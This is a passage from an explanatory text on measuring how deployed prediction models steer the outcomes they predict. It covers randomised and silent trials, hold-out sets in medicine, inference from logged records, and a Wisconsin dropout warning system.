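The learning gain needs its own sample-size calculation. The old model's loss is always 0.25, so the difference between the two models' losses in the first arm has a variance of 0.0756. Detecting a learning gain of 0.03 takes 7.85 × 0.0756 / 0.0009, or about 660 people in that arm. A trial with only 118 people in that arm would detect it about one time in five. An analyst who found a significant steering gain but no significant learning gain in such a trial might wrongly conclude that the new model had learned nothing.

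### Other designs

A trial of two models gives the split for that pair only. Other designs can answer different questions, or avoid some of the trial's problems:

| Design | What it identifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Old model live for some people, new model for others | All four losses for this pair of models | Half the participants keep the old model |
| No predictions for a random group | A model's influence compared with having no model | The group loses any benefit of the predictions |
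| Random noise in the predictions shown | How outcomes respond to larger and smaller changes in a prediction | People see predictions that someone has deliberately altered |
| Whole towns or schools assigned together | Influence that includes people's effects on their neighbours | Many more participants |
| Silent trial, in which nobody sees the new predictions | The learning gain only | Little, because nobody's treatment changes |

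### Adding noise to the predictions people see

A model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that this can make it impossible to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features behind it. Adding random noise to the predictions solves the problem, because people with identical features then see different predictions. The firm has to record the prediction each person saw.

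Suppose the platform takes users of the first type, for whom the new model predicts 0.8, and shows a prediction of 0.7 to half of them and 0.9 to the other half. In the first group 80% watch, and in the second 90%. The 0.2 difference in the prediction has changed the share who watch by 0.1, or half as much. About 200 people per group are enough to detect this effect. Showing predictions of 0.75 and 0.85 would alter each prediction less but require about 800 people per group.

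An analyst can then work out the effect of models that nobody has deployed. If the response follows a straight line, a prediction of 0.5 would lead 70% of these users to watch, which is the old population's rate. The analyst can calculate the new model's loss on that population, 0.22, without running the old model. But the trial tested only predictions between 0.7 and 0.9, so the straight line below 0.7 is an assumption.

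In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with star ratings to test whether a recommender system's predictions affect people's opinions. They had users of a film site rate films again while the site displayed a predicted rating, which the researchers sometimes raised or lowered. Users' ratings tended to move in the same direction. The researchers noted that opinions influenced in this way might be less useful for making recommendations to other users.

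Adomavicius and colleagues followed with three laboratory experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching. People's own ratings moved in proportion to the change in the displayed rating over the range tested. This gives some support to the straight-line assumption within that range.

*Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius et al., 2019), a later paper by the group, measures rating drift, the difference between a user's rating and the system's own prediction. In an invented example, a system predicts 3 stars but displays 4, and the viewer gives 3.4, so the rating drift is 0.4. If the viewer would have given 3 stars without seeing a prediction, the squared error of the displayed rating has fallen from 1 to 0.36. The whole improvement is a steering gain, since the displayed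 rating was a full star off to begin with.

The way a system presents its prediction also affects how much it influences people. *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (Emory Business) describes experiments in which people saw a prediction of how much they would like a joke, either as a score out of five or on a graphic scale from "hate it" to "love it". The graphic biased their own ratings less than the score did. A trial therefore measures the combined influence of a model and its display, so redesigning the page could change the steering gain even if the model stays the same.

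The Carlson School's page *Shawn Curley* describes an experiment in which each star added to a song's recommendation also raised participants' willingness to pay for it by 10–15%.

These early experiments mostly measured what people said or offered to pay soon after seeing a number. They show that a displayed prediction can pull opinions towards itself, but not how long the change lasts or how strongly a platform influences people by choosing which items to list first.

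### Withholding predictions

A trial that compares two models can miss steering they share. If a platform replaces one model with another that moves users equally far in the same direction, the new model's loss will be the same in both arms, so the steering gain will be zero even if both models influence people strongly. To measure that influence, the platform needs a group that receives no predictions, with shadow scores for everyone in it.

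The platform also has to decide what this group sees instead. A page has to list its videos in some order, whether alphabetical, random or chosen by an editor, and each order may affect what people watch.

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a related method for AI systems that answer questions. It rewards the system only when nobody reads its answer, so that influencing events doesn't increase its reward.

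In medicine, researchers have also proposed withholding predictions so that risk scores can be updated safely. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use influenza to illustrate the problem. Once a risk assessment has led many people to get vaccinated, a new assessment finds a much lower risk and could suggest that vaccination is no longer necessary. Liley and colleagues show that repeated updates can settle at a stable model or alternate between two values.

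One solution is a hold-out set. In each round, the hospital leaves a random group of patients without risk scores, so that the scores cannot guide their treatment, and trains the next model on that group alone. The new model then estimates the risk under ordinary care. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues warn in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022) that a hospital can't get the same result by training on patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors may use the scores to decide whom to leave untreated, which would make those patients different from the rest.

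Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also worked out how large the set should be. If it is too small, the next model will be inaccurate for everyone, but each additional person in it goes without the benefit of a score. They applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin. They assumed a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a model update every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies per update.

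Under one version of the method, the best number of women to leave without a score was 10,271 (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). Under the other, it was 13,313. These are about 2.6% and 3.3% of the total. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over the five years was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because harm can rise faster when the set is too small than when it is too large. They did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. Another hospital should therefore not copy these figures.

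The best size for the hold-out set grows more slowly than the population. If the model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, a population four times as large needs a hold-out set only twice as large.

A hold-out set of this size could also reveal fairly weak steering. When one arm is far larger than the other, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller one. To detect the steering gain of 0.009 calculated above, a platform with 400,000 users would need to withhold predictions from only about 7,500. With two equal arms, it would need 14,400 users in each.

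### The ethics of withholding a warning

Withholding predictions does little harm on a platform that predicts clicks, but in a hospital it may cause a doctor to miss a patient who is about to deteriorate. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares two real models to show how much the harm depends on the setting.

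Every month, SPARRA estimates people's risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the next year. General practitioners can look up the scores but also rely on much other information. Chislett and colleagues consider it defensible to withhold scores from a hold-out set here, because any harm is likely to be small and slow to appear. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff, who may have to act at once to save a life. Chislett and colleagues call withholding those alerts "a gross violation" of research ethics, even if patients consent.

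Asking for consent also creates a statistical problem, because people who volunteer to go without a score may differ from those who refuse. A model trained on the volunteers could be less accurate for everyone else. Random selection without consent avoids this bias but takes away patients' choice. Selecting whole hospitals or regions at random lets each doctor use all the information available locally, but the quality of care then depends on where a patient lives.

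Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that hold-out sets generally lack this justification, because withholding a score known to help denies patients a benefit, and a hospital has no reason to use a score that doesn't help. They still consider hold-out sets generally necessary for updating scores, because a score that underestimates risk can also harm patients. Two years earlier, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly argued that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, because it spreads the harm of inaccurate scores across the whole population.

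The dilemma is less serious when a model first launches. Nobody yet knows whether the score helps, so equipoise may exist. A stepped-wedge trial, in which sites start using the model in random order until all of them have it, suits this period. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that introduced a model that predicts emergency admissions into general practice this way. The analyst has to adjust for calendar time, because more sites have the model in later months.

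A trial that compares two models raises fewer objections, since every participant still gets a prediction. For a sepsis alert, it may be the only acceptable way to randomise individual patients.

### Silent trials

Hospitals often test a model silently before using it, running it on real patients as they arrive and storing its predictions without showing them to staff. This is the first arm of the two-model trial without the second. The hospital can measure the new model's loss on the existing population and, if it scores its current model on the same patients, the learning gain. It can't measure the steering gain, because staff don't see the new model's predictions and so can't act on them.

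At Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, researchers ran a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) covers 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. Length of stay needs this precaution because staff who see a prediction of five days might plan the discharge for the fifth day.

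Silent trials can also reveal drift. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) describes a system that reads clinical notes for signs of harmful reactions to treatment. During three silent months in 2025, it processed 884 notes and performed worse than it had on older records. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients. Steering cannot explain the decline because clinicians did not see the output. If the hospital had launched the system openly, the researchers could not have ruled steering out.

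In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) recommend silent deployment to check a model's accuracy and estimate how many alerts it will produce. They write that once staff act on the predictions, measuring the effect requires causal methods, preferably randomisation.

There is still little evidence about models after they leave development. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies that met their criteria. Some of those were silent evaluations or studies of monitoring methods, so fewer than 18 observed a model while it guided care.

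### Trials in which some doctors see the prediction

A few large trials have measured how predictions change patients' outcomes. They generally report deaths or diagnoses, not the model's loss, so they show the direction of steering but not the steering gain.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews a trial with 15,965 patients and 39 physicians. A model predicted each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers randomised patients individually and sent warnings only to the physicians of those in the intervention group. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died.

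The benefit appeared mainly among patients the model classified as high-risk. Their death rate was about 31% lower when their physicians received the warning (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). This comparison requires the model to classify control patients too, which is shadow scoring. The warnings were less likely to come true when physicians saw them, so the model would probably look worse at predicting deaths in the group where its warnings were saving lives.

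Showing doctors a prediction does not guarantee that they will act on it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) tested a model that detects weakly pumping hearts. Doctors ordered follow-up heart scans for 17.1% of patients in the intervention group and 17.3% in the control group. Deaths were also similar, at 4.3% and 4.5%, although the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 16% and an increase of up to 17%. The trial also found no difference among high-risk patients. If doctors do not change what they do, such a prediction has no obvious way to affect a patient's health.

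A prediction can also change what gets recorded. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) summarises a trial with 23,745 participants in England, in which a model selected people to be tested for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often goes unnoticed. Among high-risk people, doctors diagnosed this or a related condition in 5.63% of the intervention group and 4.93% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those in the intervention group who took the test, the figure was 9.41%.

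The last figure doesn't measure the effect of the prediction. People who turn up for a test may differ from those who don't, so comparing them with the whole control group loses the benefit of randomisation. Testing also finds cases that would otherwise go unrecorded. A model scored on recorded diagnoses can therefore gain accuracy without affecting anyone's heart health, because its predictions determine whom doctors test.

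### When participants affect one another

The two-arm trial assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect people in the other arm. But users share videos with friends, and doctors who get warnings about some patients may learn to spot similar signs in others. The 39 physicians in the electrocardiogram trial could have treated patients from both groups.

In the worked example, such spillovers make part of the steering gain look like a learning gain. Suppose users in the first arm pick up a third of the new model's influence from friends in the second arm, so that their probabilities move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.75 and 0.25. The new model's shadow loss in the first arm then falls from 0.22 to 0.19.

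| | Without spillovers | With spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning gain | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Steering gain | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The problem isn't visible in the total, and adding more users would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Spillovers can also make the influence look larger than it is. For example, if nurses have limited time and warnings draw them towards patients in one arm, patients in the other may get less care than they would have without a trial.

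One remedy is to randomise whole groups of people who affect one another. One trial randomised hospital units to test CONCERN, a system that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to warn that a patient may be deteriorating. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) explain in the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, that staff move around the hospital, so randomising individual patients or clinicians could have mixed the intervention and control groups.

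*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024) reports on 60,893 stays at four hospitals, where 37 units displayed the warnings and 37 did not. The intervention group had 181 deaths and the smaller control group had 265. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the warnings. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, but unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more frequent.

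During development, the model's definition of deterioration included all three of these events. If staff respond to a warning by moving the patient to intensive care, the transfer confirms the prediction, but preventing the patient's death contradicts it. The same warnings could therefore produce a positive steering gain for transfers and a negative one for deaths. An analyst who scored the model only on the combined outcome would not see either effect clearly.

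Randomising units did not keep the treatment and control groups fully separate, because patients moved between units. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient who benefited from a warning in one unit could therefore count towards the control group after a transfer.

Group randomisation also requires more people, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their losses. With 50 people per school and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The trial that needed 118 people per arm would need about 410 per arm, or nine schools. The trial of weak influence would go from 14,400 people per arm to about 50,000, or 1,000 schools.

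Some effects appear only when nearly everyone receives the prediction. If a traffic service tells 1% of drivers that a road is quiet, they can all switch to it and the forecast will still come true. If it tells every driver, the road fills up. A small trial would show almost no steering, but a full launch would have a large negative steering gain. Film-makers on a video platform might also change what they produce to suit a new model, but only once it serves most of the audience.

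To find such effects, a traffic service could vary the share of people who receive the forecast, for example by randomly assigning some towns to 10% coverage, others to 50% and the rest to 100%. It could then compare the new model's loss across the three groups. This requires many towns, and it fails if the effect crosses town boundaries. A national lender whose scores change how other lenders behave may have no separate populations to randomise.

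### Effects that outlast the trial

A trial can end before people have finished adjusting. In the worked example, users had moved only halfway after one week, so the steering gain was 0.045 instead of 0.09. Early results can also overstate the steering gain if people try a new kind of recommendation out of curiosity and then lose interest. Measuring the losses every week, rather than once at the end, shows whether the steering gain has levelled off.

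A platform can also keep a small random group on the original model for years while everyone else receives updates. That group preserves the original reference population, so the platform can calculate the steering gain from all the updates together. The group will shrink as people leave, perhaps at a different rate from other users, and analysts should keep counting those who leave in their assigned arm. Friends who use the updated service will influence those who stay, and that influence will accumulate as the trial runs.

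## What can be learned from records alone

Firms often launch a model for everyone without running a trial, and outside auditors usually have no power to run one, so they have to work from whatever records the firm kept. If the firm also saved both models, it is easy to calculate four losses: each model's loss on the records from before the launch and on those from after it. In the worked example, the new model's loss is 0.22 on the earlier records (a backtest) and 0.13 on the later ones (ordinary monitoring). The old model's loss is 0.25 on both.

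Unlike the randomised trial, the records compare December with January, and the launch may not be the only difference between the two months. So although the trial produced the same four numbers, the 0.09 difference between 0.22 and 0.13 in the records may not equal the steering gain.

### Why a backtest and a live loss differ

One possible difference is drift, which made a steering gain of 0.09 look like 0.12 in the earlier example.

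Overfitting pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose the team tried fifty versions of the new model and kept the one that did best on December's records. Part of its success was luck, so the backtest might give 0.20 even though the model's true loss on December's population is 0.22. The analyst would then report a learning gain of 0.05 instead of 0.03 and a steering gain of 0.07 instead of 0.09. The analyst can avoid this error by running the backtest on old records that the team never used to build or choose the model.

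The launch may also change whose outcomes get recorded. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) cites an early example from 1980s research on diagnostic tests. A test result can affect whether a patient has the biopsy that would settle whether the disease is present. If doctors mostly biopsy patients with a positive result, the hospital seldom learns about the sick patients the test missed. A new test that changes who gets a biopsy can therefore change the recorded error rate without changing anyone's health. The paper's literature search found only one earlier work on monitoring a model that influences its own outcomes.

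Backtests also cannot measure steering that has yet to happen. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) simulated people in four American metropolitan areas choosing where to eat, with a recommender that retrained every week for about three years. They measured accuracy in the standard way, by training each algorithm on four months of real visits and testing its predictions of later visits, which its suggestions had not influenced. Once the simulated residents began to follow the suggestions, at least a fifth of venues lost all their visitors under every algorithm. The algorithms that did best in the backtest also left residents the most segregated by income. Weng and colleagues did not report accuracy inside this feedback loop, which they call an open problem because the recommendations shape the visits that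 the algorithm has to predict.

### Why live records can hide the influence

An analyst who cannot rule out drift might look for direct evidence of influence in the live records. On the invented platform, users of the first type all see a prediction of 0.8, and 85% of them watch. Users of the second type all see 0.2, and 15% watch.

At least two explanations fit these records perfectly. In the first, users' own tastes would lead 70% of one type and 30% of the other to watch, and the predictions moved those rates to 85% and 15%. In the second, predictions have no influence, and users' own tastes lead 85% and 15% to watch. The steering gain is 0.09 under the first explanation and zero under the second. Data on another million users would not distinguish between them, because everyone of the same type saw the same prediction.

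Checking whether people with higher predictions watch more often doesn't show whether the predictions steer them. An accurate model gives higher predictions to people who are more likely to watch, so those people would watch more often even if nobody ever saw the predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* rejects this kind of test for that reason and recommends intervening on the predictions themselves.

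Mendler-Dünner and colleagues state the problem with a general model:

Y = g(X, Ŷ, noise)

The outcome Y depends on the person's features X, the prediction Ŷ, and chance. If the deployed model is a fixed function f, then Ŷ = f(X), so any effect of the prediction can be rewritten as an effect of the features. Similarly, a regression cannot separate the effect of someone's height in inches from the effect of their height in centimetres. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that an analyst cannot determine the effect of predictions from such a model's records without further assumptions.

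### Predicting from predictions

Their method is to fit a second model that predicts the outcome from both the features and the recorded prediction. To find out what would happen under an undeployed model, the analyst feeds that model's predictions into the second model. On the invented platform, a successful second model would recover the old population's behaviour, and therefore the loss of 0.22, from live records alone.

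If the records cannot separate the two effects, though, adding the old prediction as an input can make a new model worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed this with census data on incomes, to which they added a simulated influence of predictions. The deployed model was linear and had no randomness. The new model, trained on 200,000 records, learned to multiply the old prediction by a constant and ignore all other inputs.

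To see why this fails, suppose a person's outcome would be 10 without any influence from the prediction, and each unit of prediction adds half a unit. The deployed model predicts 10, so the outcome is 15, and the second model learns to forecast outcomes as 1.5 times the prediction. If a new model then replaces the deployed one and predicts 0 for the same person, the outcome is 10, but the second model forecasts 0. A model that did not use the prediction would forecast 15, an error of 5 instead of 10.

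Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which the method works. The simplest is randomness in the predictions, as in the noise experiments described earlier. A firm may have such records without having run an experiment, for example if it adds noise to its predictions to protect privacy. In the census experiments even a little noise was enough, but with 5,000 records the errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones. Lenders can rarely randomize their predictions, since random credit scores would mean random interest rates.

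The method can also work if predictions come in categories while the features vary smoothly. Suppose a bank labels applicants "safe" if their score is 600 or more and "risky" otherwise. Applicants with scores of 599 and 601 are nearly identical but receive different labels. If the default rate drops abruptly from 12% to 9% at 600, the label accounts for the three percentage points. This is a regression discontinuity, which the next section covers. Applying the same estimate to someone with a score of 700 also requires assuming that the label has the same effect on everyone. The video platform's model also makes only two different predictions, but its users' features don't vary smoothly. The users come in two distinct types, so there are no nearly identical users on either side of a threshold.

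The third condition is that the deployed model is more complicated than the true relation between features and outcomes. Suppose the true outcome is 2x + 0.5ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ is the prediction, and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x² + x. The records will then follow the curve

y = 2.5x + 0.5x²

If the analyst knows that the feature's own effect is linear, the curvature in the outcome must come from the prediction. The coefficient on x² is 1 in the prediction and 0.5 in the outcome, so each unit of prediction adds 0.5 to the outcome. Subtracting this influence leaves 2x for the feature's own effect. If the deployed model had also been linear, say ŷ = x, the records would show only y = 2.5x, and the analyst couldn't tell how much of the 2.5 came from the feature and how much from the prediction.

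All of this depends on knowing that the feature's own effect is a straight line. If it could be curved, the records would be equally consistent with predictions having no influence on outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider the third condition reasonable for modern models, which often have far more parameters than the relation they describe. But a good model is supposed to resemble that relation. If influence is proportional to the prediction, and a firm has retrained its model until it is stable and exactly right on average, the model's predictions are a multiple of the features' own effect, and the third condition fails. Records from such a model can therefore be less informative than records from its less accurate predecessors.

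The method also assumes that a model affects each person only through the prediction made about them, and that it does not change their features. It does not cover users who watch a video because the platform recommended it to a friend, or applicants who close credit lines to look safer.

### Using repeated interactions

Platforms deal with the same people week after week. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show that records of these repeated interactions can reveal a platform's influence even if its recommendations follow a fixed rule. They borrow from control theory, the study of systems that a controller repeatedly adjusts. In their model, viewing depends on the previous week's viewing and recommendations, and on chance events. The platform bases its recommendations on current viewing and its previous recommendations.

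Suppose two users each watch two hours of cooking videos this week. The first watched far more last week because a friend who loves cooking was staying. The platform changes its recommendations gradually, so it now shows the first user ten cooking videos and the second user five. If users like the first watch an hour more of cooking videos next week than users like the second, each extra recommendation adds about 12 minutes.

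The comparison needs two chance events. The friend's visit made the platform's recommendations to the two users differ. Something else, such as a busy week at work, then brought the first user's viewing back down to the second user's level. Cheng and colleagues prove that two such events are enough if the recommendations respond sufficiently to changes in viewing, and that fewer than two are not enough in general. One can be enough if all the relationships are linear and the records cover at least two earlier periods.

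The main assumption is that the past matters only through the most recent week. If the friend gave the first user a lasting taste for cooking, the comparison would wrongly attribute that taste to the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues suggest including long-term habits in each week's record, such as the share of a user's clicks that go to each category.

Matching users on a longer history would rely less on this assumption, but it soon leaves some groups with nothing to compare. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with avocado sales in American regions from 2015 to 2018, treating the price as the seller's action. They grouped periods by whether recent sales had been high or low. When they used one previous period, every group contained both high and low prices. When they used nine, 73 of the 145 groups, holding about a quarter of the data, contained no high price to compare with the low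 ones.

### Scoring a risk model as if nobody had been treated

A hospital's records have a different gap. Once staff treat the patients whom a model marks as high-risk, the records don't show what would have happened to those patients without treatment. The hospital may still be able to estimate this from similar patients who went untreated.

As an invented example, suppose 100 patients have a 60% risk of a complication if untreated and another 100 have a 10% risk. The model predicts both risks correctly. Doctors treat 75 of the high-risk patients, which lowers their risk to 10%, and nobody in the low-risk group. There are three ways to calculate the model's squared error:

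| Patients scored | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Everyone, with the outcomes that occurred | 0.2025 |
| Untreated patients only | 0.12 |
| Untreated patients, weighted to represent everyone | 0.165 |

The first figure penalises the model for predicting complications that treatment prevented. The second is too low because the untreated patients are mostly low-risk patients, whose outcomes are easier to predict. In the third, each untreated high-risk patient counts four times because only one in four went untreated. This figure matches the loss the model would have had if doctors had treated no one. With "no treatment" as the reference, the steering gain is 0.165 − 0.2025 = −0.0375.

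*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives three conditions for this calculation. One person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. The records must contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. If doctors leave some patients untreated because they look well, and don't record that, the untreated patients will be healthier than they appear in the records. Finally, everyone must have had some chance of going untreated. If doctors treat every high-risk patient, there are no untreated high-risk patients to count four times.

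Coston and colleagues improve on simple weighting with a "doubly robust" estimate. They first use the untreated cases to fit a model, s(X), that predicts each person's outcome without treatment. They then correct it with the errors it makes on those cases:

average of s(X) + w × (Y − s(X))

The weight w is zero for people who received treatment. For everyone else, it is one divided by their estimated chance of going untreated, so it is 4 for the high-risk patients above. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the model of who gets treated is correct. To estimate the loss, the analyst can replace each person's outcome with their squared error.

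The method was tested on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The treatment is an investigation, and the outcome is another call about the same child within six months. One model was trained on all the outcomes, and a second was trained to predict what would happen without an investigation. The first scored better under ordinary evaluation, but the second scored better under the doubly robust evaluation. A separate check also supported the second model. If each model selected half of all calls for investigation, the first would miss nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed the child from home, while the second would catch 73% of them.

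Treatment may also begin long after the prediction. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, handle this by following each patient only until treatment starts and giving extra weight to similar patients who remain untreated. In their simulations, the simple method of scoring only patients who stayed untreated could make a useful model look worse than giving everyone the average risk. When they deliberately violated their own method's assumptions, its estimates were biased, but less so than the simple method's in 58 of 64 comparisons.

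They tested the approach on records of 43,190 people who had joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant. The average predicted risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% after one. Compared with giving everyone the average risk, the predictions reduced squared error by 66.8% without a transplant and 12.0% after one. A single accuracy figure for whichever treatment each patient received would hide this difference in accuracy.

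### When the reference is "no score"

Without the model, doctors would still have treated some patients. To measure the effect of the score, an analyst therefore needs to compare it with a population in which doctors decide for themselves, rather than one in which nobody is treated.

In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij propose a practical way to find it. Doctors write down what they intend to do before they see the score, then see it and treat the patient as they think best. The analyst uses the live records to estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment, then combines these risks with the doctors' original intentions.

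Suppose the doctors in the example would have treated 30 of the 100 high-risk patients without the score, instead of the 75 they treated with it. The group's average risk would have been 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45%, and the model's squared error on all 200 patients would have been 0.18. The steering gain with "no score" as the reference is therefore 0.18 − 0.2025 = −0.0225. With "no treatment" as the reference, it was −0.0375.

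This works if the score affects patients only through the recorded treatment, and if the records include anything else that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the method cannot work unless the recorded variables capture all of the score's influence. The same approach can test a model before launch. One doctor sees the score and only writes down a decision, while another treats the patient without seeing the score. After months of working with the score, a doctor's intentions may change, and they would then no longer represent those of doctors at a hospital that had never used one.

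### Assuming how people respond

An analyst can fill the remaining gaps with an explicit model of people's behaviour. At one extreme, the analyst assumes the whole response. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, consider patients whose illness may get worse because a gloomy prognosis causes stress. If the prognosis turns a risk of p into 0.8p + 0.2, it raises a 50% risk to 60%. A hospital that knew this formula could estimate the live loss without bias before launch. The paper also shows that no such estimate is possible if the response could take any form. The hospital cannot tell from its old records whether 0.2 is the right number, so a steering gain calculated this way is reliable only if the assumed formula is.

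Estimating the response from several past deployments is usually better. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study a method in which a firm deploys a variety of models, fits a simple formula to people's responses, and uses it to find the model with the lowest live loss. They prove that the chosen model's live loss exceeds the best possible by at most twice the sum of two errors. One comes from limited data and typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The other comes from using the wrong formula and remains however much data the firm collects.

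The second error can make up most of a steering estimate. Suppose the video platform has shown first-type users predictions of 0.8 and 0.9, and 85% and 90% of them watched. A straight line through these points implies that 70% would watch at a prediction of 0.5, which gives a steering gain of 0.09. But perhaps users ignore any prediction below 0.7. Then 80% would watch at 0.5, and if the second type behaves symmetrically, the new model's loss on the old population is 0.16 and the steering gain is only 0.03. Both formulas fit the records exactly, but the steering gains they give differ by a factor of three.

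Lin and Zrnic still defend imperfect formulas, because methods that assume no formula can need far more data. For a model with nine parameters, halving the guaranteed error of one such method takes roughly a thousand times as much data, while halving the first error in their own method takes about four times as much.

*Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2024) assumes less about the shape of the response. In its main example, workers decide whether to train for a job after seeing how strictly an employer screens applicants. Each worker trains if the expected gain in wages exceeds a personal cost that the employer cannot see. Suppose 30% train when the expected gain is $2,000 and 60% when it is $5,000. Under a new policy that makes the expected gain $3,500, the share who train must lie between 30% and 60%. Deploying more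 policies narrows this range, and the share need not rise in a straight line.

A firm that retrains often may already have records from many deployments. On the invented platform, successive deployments predicted 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for first-type users, and 70%, 80% and 85% of them watched. These figures fit a straight-line response exactly, but because the predictions rose each time, steady growth in users' interest could produce the same pattern. Records are more useful for distinguishing these explanations if the firm rolled back an update or launched it in different regions at different times.

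Statisticians have recently begun to work out how uncertain such estimates are. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) constructs confidence regions for the stable model that account for unfinished retraining. With a million users, an ordinary confidence interval around the platform's latest prediction of 0.85 would be tiny and would exclude the stable prediction of 0.9. If each round of retraining halves the remaining distance, the last step from 0.8 to 0.85 leaves up to 0.05 to go, so the interval should be wider by that much. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) tests confidence intervals in simulations where the true response is curved but the analyst fits a straight line. An analyst who reports a steering gain from a response model should likewise try several formulas and publish the range of answers, because a standard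 error from one formula doesn't account for the chance that the formula is wrong.

### What to log from the first day

Each of these methods needs information that firms often throw away. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely include even the deployed model's predictions.

| What to record | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Outcomes from before the first model | To score later models on a population without predictions |
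| The exact prediction each person saw, with the time and model version | To estimate how outcomes respond to predictions |
| Each person's features at that moment | To score any other model fairly later on |
| Any noise or random choice, with its probabilities | To compare similar people who saw different predictions |
| What the screen displayed, and in what order | To separate a new model from a new page design |
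| Each person's recommendations and behaviour, period by period | To use chance events in repeated interactions |
| The action staff took, and what they intended before seeing the score | To estimate what would have happened without the score |
| Other information that staff relied on | To find comparable untreated people |
| Missing outcomes and departures, with the reasons | To detect changes in who gets measured |

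A firm that forgot to log its predictions can sometimes recover them by running the saved model on the saved features, provided it added no random noise to the original predictions. But once a doctor has seen a score, the firm can't go back and ask her beforehand what she would have done without it.

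## Natural experiments in schools, shops and housing

Analysts can learn far more from records when some accident has changed the predictions people saw. A threshold in a state's rules can give nearly identical students different labels, and a software update can change a house's published value overnight without any change to the house. Economists call such events natural experiments. Each one shows the effect of a prediction only for the people it affects.

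### A cut-off in Wisconsin's schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). It used more than 40 facts about a student and their school to predict the student's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools could log in to see this prediction and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The department recommended attending to high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

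In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023, also published in conference proceedings in 2025), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied about 215,000 eighth-graders who had a score and a recorded graduation outcome. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen graduate had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time.

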